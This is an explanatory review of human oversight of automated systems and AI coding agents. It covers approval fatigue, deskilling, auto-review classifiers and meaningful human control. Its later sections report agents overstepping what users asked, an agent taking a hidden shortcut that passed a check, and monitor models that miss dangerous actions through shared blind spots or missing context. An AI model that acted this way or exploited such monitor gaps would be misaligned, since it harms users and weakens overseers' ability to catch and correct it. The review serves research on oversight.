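The supervisor may be worst prepared for a hazard that the predictor's designers never considered. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that an AI system with a narrow task can leave out an unexpected hazard just when the person relying on it is least ready to notice it. For example, a predictor that scores only steering and braking errors would not warn about smoke coming from the back of a van. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports similar evidence for cases where the operator is software. In that study, 36 people overseeing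 a coding agent were confident while missing defects that their generic checks did not expose.

### When conditions change

Now suppose the company buys vans that steer differently, and this distribution shift cuts the predictor's sensitivity from 90% to 50%. The predictor then catches 25 of every 50 serious errors. The table assumes that the new vans don't affect the supervisor's own ability to spot errors and that the supervisor deals correctly with every real alert.

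| Who is watching | Errors missed with the old vans | Errors missed with the new vans |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 15 | 15 |
| Predictor, with nobody watching unflagged feeds | 5 | 25 |
| Both, if the supervisor catches 70% of unflagged errors | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Both, if the supervisor catches 20% of unflagged errors | 4 | 20 |

Every arrangement that includes the predictor is safer than the supervisor alone with the old vans, but with the new vans the predictor improves safety only if the supervisor still catches more than 40% of the errors it doesn't flag. In Matzen and colleagues' third experiment, people using a 90% accurate program whose only errors were misses found 37% of the Ts it missed. This is weak evidence about professional supervisors watching vans, but it suggests that catching more than 40% is not trivial.

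Average safety can rise while protection against unfamiliar failures falls. If a tenth of all serious errors happen in unfamiliar conditions, a predictor that nobody backs up misses 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25 = 7 errors in every 50, less than half as many as the supervisor alone. A manager looking only at the yearly total would see this improvement, but not that the miss rate in unfamiliar conditions has risen from 30% to 50%.

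Whether this is a good trade depends on how bad the unfamiliar errors are. In this example, each one would have to do nine times as much harm as an ordinary error to cancel out the gain. That is a large difference, but it is possible in a fleet where ordinary errors mostly mean scraped kerbs and unfamiliar ones mean hitting people.

### Is it reasonable to look less?

Calling an observer complacent implies that they should have checked more, but sometimes other work was a better use of their time. In the original example, a supervisor who answers 1,040 alerts at 20 seconds each spends about 5.8 hours and finds 45 errors, or one every eight minutes. If they spend the remaining 8.1 hours watching unflagged feeds and catch 70% of the errors there, they find 3.5 more, or one every 2.3 hours. If they have other useful work to do, giving up much of that watching seems rational.

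*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* makes a more formal version of this objection. Its model assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention between tasks in a flight simulation, which gives a standard for how much checking is enough. By this measure, people in earlier experiments who had constant, highly reliable automation incurred a higher penalty than others but became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient. Still, the model's best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, so by that standard reliability alone was no reason to check less.

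People also seem able to adjust when they know what kind of mistakes to expect. Matzen and colleagues describe an experiment by Dixon and colleagues in which participants whose automation was prone to misses relied on it less and kept watching the raw data.

In the van example, the argument for reduced checking holds up well until the new vans arrive. Watching the unflagged feeds in the supervisor's spare hours would then turn up 17.5 errors, or one every 28 minutes. This makes the watching five times as valuable, but the supervisor could hardly tell from the alerts. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, there are 1,020 alerts instead of 1,040, and 25 of them are real instead of 45. That drop could just as well mean that the drivers made fewer errors that day.

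The clearest evidence of the change is in the feeds that the supervisor has stopped watching. Anyone still watching them would find 17 or 18 unflagged errors instead of three or four and would almost certainly notice the increase, but the supervisor might not learn of the problem until a van hit something. The argument for checking little depends on knowing the predictor's miss rate, and checking is one of the main ways to find out when that rate has changed.

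Even a supervisor who knew the odds exactly might look less than everyone else would want. In an economic model by Mackowiak, people who can process only a limited amount of information are unprepared for a situation if it is improbable, if it calls for a response unrelated to the usual one, and if each person's best action depends on doing much the same as others. Under some conditions in the model, society would be better off if people thought more carefully about rare events. In the control room, the supervisor's interests can conflict with other people's for a simpler reason, which is that extra watching is tiring and boring for the supervisor, while a missed error is most likely to harm people on the road.

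## Can an observer who no longer watches still step in?

Suppose the predictor correctly raises an alert for van four. The supervisor last looked at that feed two hours ago and has about thirty seconds to work out what is wrong and respond. Even a correct alert helps only if the supervisor can still do both in that time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic reason to doubt that an observer can still step in comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge argues that engineers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can and leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. Typically, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

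To take over, operators need manual skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing. Bainbridge argues that they get all three from running the plant. Experienced operators can move a process smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, but after a long time only watching, they may overshoot and keep correcting, as beginners do. People also recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they learn it properly only by acting and seeing the result. An up-to-date picture takes time to build, so operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

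Automation takes away this everyday work and leaves people with the emergencies. Something has usually gone wrong by the time an operator takes over, so the job needs more skill than usual, but the operator's skills have declined from lack of practice. An operator who is out of practice also can't easily tell whether the plant is behaving oddly or they have misjudged a correction.

Calling in a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because supervisors who haven't kept up their own knowledge and skill can't take over either. Bainbridge also mentions a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who used to run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills. In the van control room, the first supervisors to use the predictor would have spent years watching feeds without it. The manager could therefore learn little from a successful first year about how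 people hired five years later would cope.

Bainbridge relied mostly on reasoning, and later researchers have tested parts of her argument. They have studied two kinds of loss. People can lose track of the current situation within minutes, whereas their skills probably take weeks or months to fade. For example, a supervisor who comes back from lunch has lost track of the vans but is as skilled as before.

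### Losing track of the situation

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, tested how automation affects situation awareness, a person's understanding of what is going on. They automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that imitates a specialist's decisions, varied how much control people kept, and then made the program fail. People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. Those who had kept some control over the decisions retained more awareness than those who had handed them over completely. Endsley and Kiris think the most likely cause of the lost awareness was the shift from actively working things out to passively receiving the answers.

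Distraction is an unlikely explanation, because navigation was the participants' only task. In Parasuraman and colleagues' flight simulation, people with nothing else to do caught the software's misses very efficiently. The results may differ because anyone looking at a gauge can see that its pointer has shifted, while choosing a route requires understanding the situation. A supervisor deciding whether to stop a van in traffic also has to understand the situation.

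Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe a more general pattern. (DOA stands for degree of automation.) More automation improves performance and reduces workload while it works, but makes performance worse when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch had led a meta-analysis of 18 experiments in 2014 to test it. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the versions of the system by how much they automated and by how people did with them. They then measured how well the two rankings agreed, using Kendall's tau. If there are no ties,

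τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Three versions of a system make three pairs. If people did better with every step up in automation, tau is +1. If one pair goes the other way, it is (2 − 1) / 3, or about 0.33. These were the averages:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
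| Performance after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance. The figures measure how consistently each outcome rose or fell, not by how much. In 14 of the 18 experiments, the participants were students.

Performance after a failure suffered most when the automation chose actions rather than only analysing information. In experiments where it chose actions, the average tau was −0.90, although this average comes from only two experiments. This is mildly encouraging for the van control room, since a forecast is a form of analysis. But a supervisor who stops any van with a high number, without working out why it is high, is in effect letting the predictor choose the action.

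Professionals may be less vulnerable than students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) put licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator with software that helped them carry out procedures. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness rose and they coped no worse with failures. Wickens and colleagues object that the failure was a stuck valve in the plant, while the software kept working. They add that the awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings mattered, not what the readings currently were, and that each condition had only eight crews. Judging by their own ratings, the crews also felt more out of the loop with more automation.

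The objection about the valve seems right, and it applies to offloading. When the predictor flags a driver's error, the situation is like the stuck valve, because the aid is still working and can help. If the predictor misses the error, the aid itself has failed, and the nuclear experiment did not test that.

### Losing the skill

The best-known evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist passes a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspected growths on the screen. Endoscopists are operators, since they carry out the procedure themselves, but the evidence concerns their skill at spotting something in a moving picture, which the van supervisor also needs.

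Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. The drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

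However, the study was observational, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme halfway through it, on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, so the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, for reasons that age and sex don't capture. On days with AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also lower than their rate without AI a few months earlier, though not significantly. A change in the patients would lower detection both with and without AI, but deskilling could too, if the AI system made up for only part of the loss.

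Budzyń and colleagues also had no data on how long the endoscopists spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient hardly changed. They described their work as hypothesis-generating in a reply to critics in the journal.

Later evidence is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through about 5,000 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. Mori also worked on the Polish study. They measured the percentage of patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, so their results are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

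| | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction or removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group did significantly better or worse after the AI system was removed than before it was introduced. Both groups could still have lost some skill. The experienced group's confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in Poland. AI had not helped these endoscopists, so they may never have come to rely on it. The inexperienced group gained more than a year of practice during the study, which could have hidden some deskilling.

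Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. But Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline at a Japanese centre that had AI in half its rooms for three years. Endoscopists who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving even without AI. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* points out that the study covered a single centre and that the research team included developers of the AI system.

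On balance, the case for lasting deskilling in colonoscopy is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, rates the Polish result as only an early signal, even without the Norwegian and Japanese findings, which its search did not pick up.

If the Polish drop was real, the endoscopists may have lost concentration rather than ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and focused without it. In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that endoscopists may instead shift their attention, for example from scanning every frame to making sure the camera sees the whole bowel wall. They regard this as harmless as long as hospitals preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

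### What the observer can still judge

Most people in these studies were carrying out a task themselves, with varying amounts of help. There is much less evidence on people who oversee other people. *Out-of-the-loop performance problems and the use of intermediate levels of automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) classes monitoring as out-of-the-loop work. On that view, a supervisor who watches six feeds is already out of the loop, and offloading moves them further out because they wait for alerts instead of watching. An experiment could have some observers watch continuously and others wait for alerts, then test how well each group judged a developing problem. There seems to be no such experiment with human operators, though one may exist.

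A more accurate predictor gives a supervisor who looks only at alerts less idea of what ordinary driving looks like. In the 10,000-interval example, 9,950 intervals are normal. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the supervisor sees 995 of them. At 1%, they see about 100, or roughly eight minutes of normal driving per driver in a 14-hour period. Those minutes are also unusual, since the predictor flagged them as potentially dangerous.

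When an alert sounds, this supervisor can still see that van four is drifting towards a nearby parked lorry. They are less able to judge whether the driver always passes this close, or whether the steering has been getting worse all afternoon. A recording could show them, but they have only thirty seconds to catch up, whereas Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves at least fifteen minutes.

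How much this matters depends on what the supervisor has to do. Pressing the stop button takes almost no skill, and if stopping is safe, the supervisor can do it first and investigate later. Stopping on a fast road may be more dangerous than carrying on, so there the supervisor has to understand the situation first. Speaking to the driver requires some idea of what is going wrong and what will help this driver. A supervisor who has to take the wheel needs the manual skill that Bainbridge wrote about and faces much the same problem as the drivers in the takeover studies.

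### Can practice replace the lost exposure?

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that was impossible, giving them simulator practice. A crude simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast, accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argued that training for extreme situations must teach general strategies rather than specific responses.

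Airlines already rely on regular practice to prepare pilots for rare emergencies. Kalache (2026), in *AI handles incidents, engineers lose touch with their systems*, notes that modern turbine engines shut down in flight less than once per 100,000 hours, so a pilot may never experience a shutdown outside a simulator. US airline captains must complete training or a proficiency check every six months, including emergencies such as an engine failure during take-off. Kalache wants similar exercises for engineers who respond to software failures, but offers no data on whether the exercises preserve skill. Kalache also works for a company that has helped develop such exercises.

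Simulators let pilots rehearse events they would otherwise never meet, but occasional sessions may not be able to replace everyday practice. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation has weakened airline pilots' manual flying. If so, periodic checks have not fully made up for the lost flying. Pilots can also misread a real emergency. Kalache describes TransAsia Airways Flight 235, on which the crew misidentified an engine problem shortly after take-off and crashed 117 seconds after the first warning. The accident shows how little time there may be to recover from a wrong diagnosis, though a single case can't show whether simulator training works.

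In medicine, van de Sande and colleagues and *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, recommend regular practice with the AI system switched off. The Polish study gives this recommendation little support. After the system arrived, the endoscopists still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without it. If they did lose skill, that much unaided work didn't prevent it, and if they didn't, there was no loss for practice to remedy.

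If the van supervisor spent half an hour of each shift with the predictor hidden, they would watch 360 thirty-second intervals across the six feeds. That would restore some sense of how each driver normally drives. But with serious errors in only 0.5% of intervals, the supervisor could expect to see fewer than two, and might not find out about any they missed. A simulator can supply many more errors and show the supervisor afterwards which ones they missed.

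After either kind of practice, the supervisor still doesn't know what van four has been doing for the past two hours. Practice also takes up some of the time the predictor was supposed to save. Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

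## What changes when the operator is an AI agent?

When a programmer asks an AI agent to fix a bug, the agent reads the code, plans a repair, edits files, runs commands on the programmer's computer, looks at the results and tries again. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, treat this loop of planning, acting and observing as what makes a system an agent. The agent is now the operator, and the programmer is the observer who also set the task and wants it finished.

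Most of the evidence comes from coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. In its manual mode, Claude Code waits for the user's approval before it runs a command or changes a file, which puts the user in the loop. Newer modes send these requests to a second model, which approves most of them and blocks a few. This model serves as a predictor, but it evaluates one proposed action at a time, while an assessor estimates whether the agent will succeed at the whole task.

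### Watching software instead of people

An agent is easier to oversee than a driver in one respect, because it does nothing while it waits for approval. The observer can take an hour to review a single command, whereas a van keeps moving while its observer thinks. That hour still delays the agent's work, which is a good reason to answer quickly.

The volume is much harder to deal with. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes a test in which a team of five agents had to answer a quiz question about which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that a person checking the answer would need about half an hour to read.

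Agents also make unfamiliar kinds of errors. According to Reid and colleagues, language models are prone to inventing answers, losing track of long tasks, changing their responses when the wording changes slightly, and misstating their confidence. The students in Kandul's study found an AI player's landings harder to predict than a person's, even though they could see the whole task on one screen.

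Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on routine analyses. In one task, an agent had to use camera tracking data to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

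Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between the two without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher's quick check was that the left and right legs should alternate, but this misses the error because they still alternate when every label is off by one frame.

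These cases come from one laboratory, where researchers mostly examined the work afterwards, so they show how such errors can go unnoticed but not how common they are. Passi and Singh conclude that an observer needs knowledge of the system, a view of what it is doing, control over it and a chance to intervene in time. They argue that developers mostly provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, and neglect what the observer needs to know and see. An approval request for the fly analysis would have shown a short, harmless-looking script.

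### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve too many requests stop reading them properly, which is known as *approval fatigue*. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who gets five requests a day with one who gets five hundred. The first can read each request, but the second is likely to approve a harmful request out of habit after seeing three hundred harmless ones.

Usage data are consistent with this. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This alone proves little, since 97% of the requests may well be safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they are willing to say no, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Many also avoid being asked. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't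 ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the agent's request gave too little information to judge (some reports involved both). For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a lasting preference.

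The most direct evidence is an experiment Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may be because people who click without reading reach 50 requests sooner.

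The testers had no code of their own to lose, so 13.6% may be lower than a typical developer would manage. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify making automated approval the default. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) nevertheless supports the same conclusion. In it, people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results from 113 participants, a human had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

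### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people's habits change as they use Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. But interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

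Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee agents but have changed how they do it. They watch the work and step in when something goes wrong, instead of approving each step.

That is plausible, but part of the rise in interruptions comes from the switch to automatic approval itself, because users who no longer approve each step can stop the agent only by interrupting it. Many interruptions also have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came because the user already had enough help. The data don't include the bad actions that nobody interrupted, so the 9% doesn't measure how well experienced users watch. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

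Watching an agent gets less practical as its turns get longer. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Among outside developers who build on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

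Less intervention can also mean the agent has improved. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) proposes, as a hypothesis for later studies, that developers who watch an agent's output and interrupt it read its approval requests less closely. If so, combining these two safeguards protects developers less than it seems to. Few developers could check afterwards what they had let through, because only 20% logged or audited their agents' actions.

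### Checks that miss the defect

An observer who plans to interrupt has to notice that something is wrong. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they checked less after a system had repeatedly been right, and several realised only later that they had accepted something without checking it properly.

The researchers then gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. In two tasks, the code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made an automatic test fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect that the test did not catch. The researchers had told the programmers that the test covered only basic functions.

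Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). They rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five for 34 of the 43 defects they failed to fix.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants tried to check beyond running the required test, but they checked something specific to the task's requirements in only 40. Those checks produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases. Participants recognised the defect in 30 cases and fixed it in 26, and two more fixes came about in other ways. In a billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. A participant had to suspect that refunds might be a problem before thinking of that test.

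A visible failure made people more careful, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence, but it fits the interviews, in which people described relaxing once things went well.

The 39% is specific to these defects, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Participants also had little at stake, but two-thirds of the tasks contained a defect, which should have made them more suspicious than they would be at work.

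Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programming skill helped, but programming is also the work people hand to the agent.

### Does overseeing degrade the overseer?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". They say an observer needs attention, a current understanding of what the agent is doing and enough expertise to judge it. Agents produce more than anyone can review and keep asking for approval, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent's plan accurately describes what it will do. Agents also do the work that would have kept people's skills up. As in Bainbridge's account of process plants, people become less ready to step in as the automation gets better.

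Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on how users respond. If tired users approve any plan that reads smoothly, training could favour agents that produce confident, easily skimmed plans. Users would then scrutinise the plans even less, which would create a feedback loop.

This is a position paper with no new experiment, and some steps in its argument have better support than others. The research it reviews, together with the usage data above, is good evidence that people tire of giving approvals and lose track of what automation is doing. The evidence for a lasting loss of ability is weaker. Some of it comes from people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than from people who oversaw an agent. The colonoscopy studies of lasting deskilling have mixed results. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to measure how well the same people catch agents'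 errors before and after months of supervising agents.

Participants in a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, however, seem to have become better at overseeing an agent over about an hour. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. But before the second round they saw how their first three solutions had done, and a user who approves a command rarely gets such feedback.

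The feedback loop is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Their claim that approval is a poor measure of quality is well supported. Suppose one request in 100 is dangerous, and users approve 97% of the safe requests and 86% of the dangerous ones, roughly in line with Anthropic's figures. Then 0.9% of the approved requests are dangerous, compared with 1% of all requests, so a user's approval barely changes the chance that a request is dangerous. None of these studies tested whether training on such approvals has made any agent harder to oversee.

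Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. These differences would make adapting difficult, but Anthropic's experienced users have clearly adapted in some way. It is unknown whether they oversee agents better or worse as a result.

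### Handing approvals to another model

Developers have responded to approval fatigue by sending fewer requests to people. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a version for Codex that changes who reviews the agent's requests without expanding the agent's permissions. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. A separate model now gives or refuses that approval, taking into account what the user asked for and how much damage the action could do.

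Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect of automatic review with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewing model, which approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue. After the other three, it stopped and asked the user, who therefore answered three questions instead of 720.

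In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, a similar system, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that low-risk actions, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. A fast check screens all other actions, and a slower one reviews any that the fast one flags. After refusing three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the system prompts the user.

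Both companies have published error rates:

| System | Dangerous actions missed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast check only | 6.6% of 52 real cases | 8.5% of 10,000 real actions |
| Claude Code, both checks | 17% of the same cases | 0.4% of the same actions |
| Claude Code, later test | 11% of 1,053 planted commands | – |
| Codex | 9.7% of synthetic cases | 0.9% of requests that users had approved |

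The rows can't be ranked against each other because each test used different cases, but the first two show the usual trade-off between misses and false alarms. Adding the slower check cuts false alarms from about 850 to 40 in 10,000 safe actions, but lets more than twice as many dangerous actions through. OpenAI made a similar choice for its automated code reviewer, letting it catch somewhat fewer problems on the grounds that people bypass a check that raises too many false alarms. The 0.9% for Codex may include some correct blocks, because users who approve requests without reading them will have approved some dangerous ones.

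The case for the change is that people weren't reading the requests. Anthropic ran its classifier, the model that does the checking, on the same commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The classifier caught 89%. If the testers had also reviewed every command, they would have caught six more. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the classifier's misses were harder than average for people to catch too.

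Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. It also covers only flagged sessions, and the safety systems may flag one mode more often than the other.

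Auto mode is being compared with what people typically do. Anthropic says it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reads every request carefully, and still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Automatic approval also lets agents do more. If people miss 86% of dangerous actions and the classifier misses 17%, the classifier's advantage disappears once agents attempt about five times as many dangerous actions.

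### Shared blind spots

The main objection to using one model to check another is that both may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors overlap, and overlap more when the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Anthropic checks Claude with a Claude model. In OpenAI's separate system for reviewing code, the writer and the reviewer are part of the same model, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025). Adding more judges has limited benefit because averaging doesn't remove the errors they share, which is also true of human raters (*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, 2026).

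Anthropic's account of its misses suggests that this happens in practice. In most of the 52 real cases, Claude had tried to be helpful and gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed changes does not permit overwriting the project's shared history. The agent had read too much into the user's words, and then the classifier did the same.

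The miss rate was also higher on these real cases (17%) than on the planted commands (11%). A shared blind spot would produce that difference, but the classifier may have changed between the two tests, and with only 52 real cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the test leaves out actions that neither people nor models recognised as dangerous, which are the ones a shared blind spot would hide.

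Some blind spots come from what information the judge receives. In an example from *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judging model flagged an answer only when it also had the three passages behind the answer. Anthropic leaves the agent's explanations out of the classifier's input so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the decision. The classifier did better without them, and leaving them out gives it some independence from the agent even when both models come from the same family. But the classifier also doesn't see the results of earlier commands, so it can't always tell whether the agent looked up the name of the job it is about to cancel or made it up. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. Copying a customer list into a folder may be fine, and so may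 publishing the folder, as long as the agent doesn't do both.

These checks are also designed to stop dangerous actions, but many problems are ordinary mistakes. Using one fly to represent the whole group doesn't delete or leak anything, so even a perfect classifier would have allowed it. Someone still has to notice that kind of error in the finished analysis, and with automatic approval they may not have seen any of the steps that led to it.

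## When does a human remain meaningfully in the loop?

A programmer who has switched on automatic approval can still stop the agent at any moment, and the van supervisor can still order any van to stop, but they may no longer know enough to use that power well. They may lack what is usually called *meaningful human control*. *Who is controlling whom?* (Christen, Burri and colleagues, 2023) traces the phrase to debates about autonomous weapons, where it expressed the demand that such weapons comply with the laws of war. It has since spread to AI in general, and critics complain that nobody has defined it properly.

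### Two accounts of control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define such control by two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Tracking* means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. *Tracing* means that at least one of those people understands both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

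Suppose a child is about to step in front of van two and the driver hasn't noticed. If the predictor uses only data on the driver's eyes and steering, and the supervisor watches only flagged feeds, the child's presence doesn't affect what the van does, so the control room fails on tracking. It might still pass on tracing, because the manager who bought the predictor may have studied its test results and accepted responsibility for its misses. On this account, the person in control need not be the one at the screen, and having a stop button doesn't determine whether anyone is in control.

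Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead what the person at the screen needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they meet four conditions:

- *Causal power* is the ability to change what the system does, or the effects of what it does. A stop button that isn't connected to anything doesn't count.
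- *Epistemic access* is enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it.
- *Self-control* is the ability to choose any of the available actions and carry it out, which includes being able to stay attentive.
- *Fitting intentions* are a wish to reduce the risk while giving due weight to other people's interests.

By their definition, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for dealing with the risk, which they summarize as "Effectiveness = Moral Responsibility + Fitting Intentions". Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much is enough depends on the job. The overseer of a factory robot might need a stop button, while the overseer of a program that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard a ranking and report the problem.

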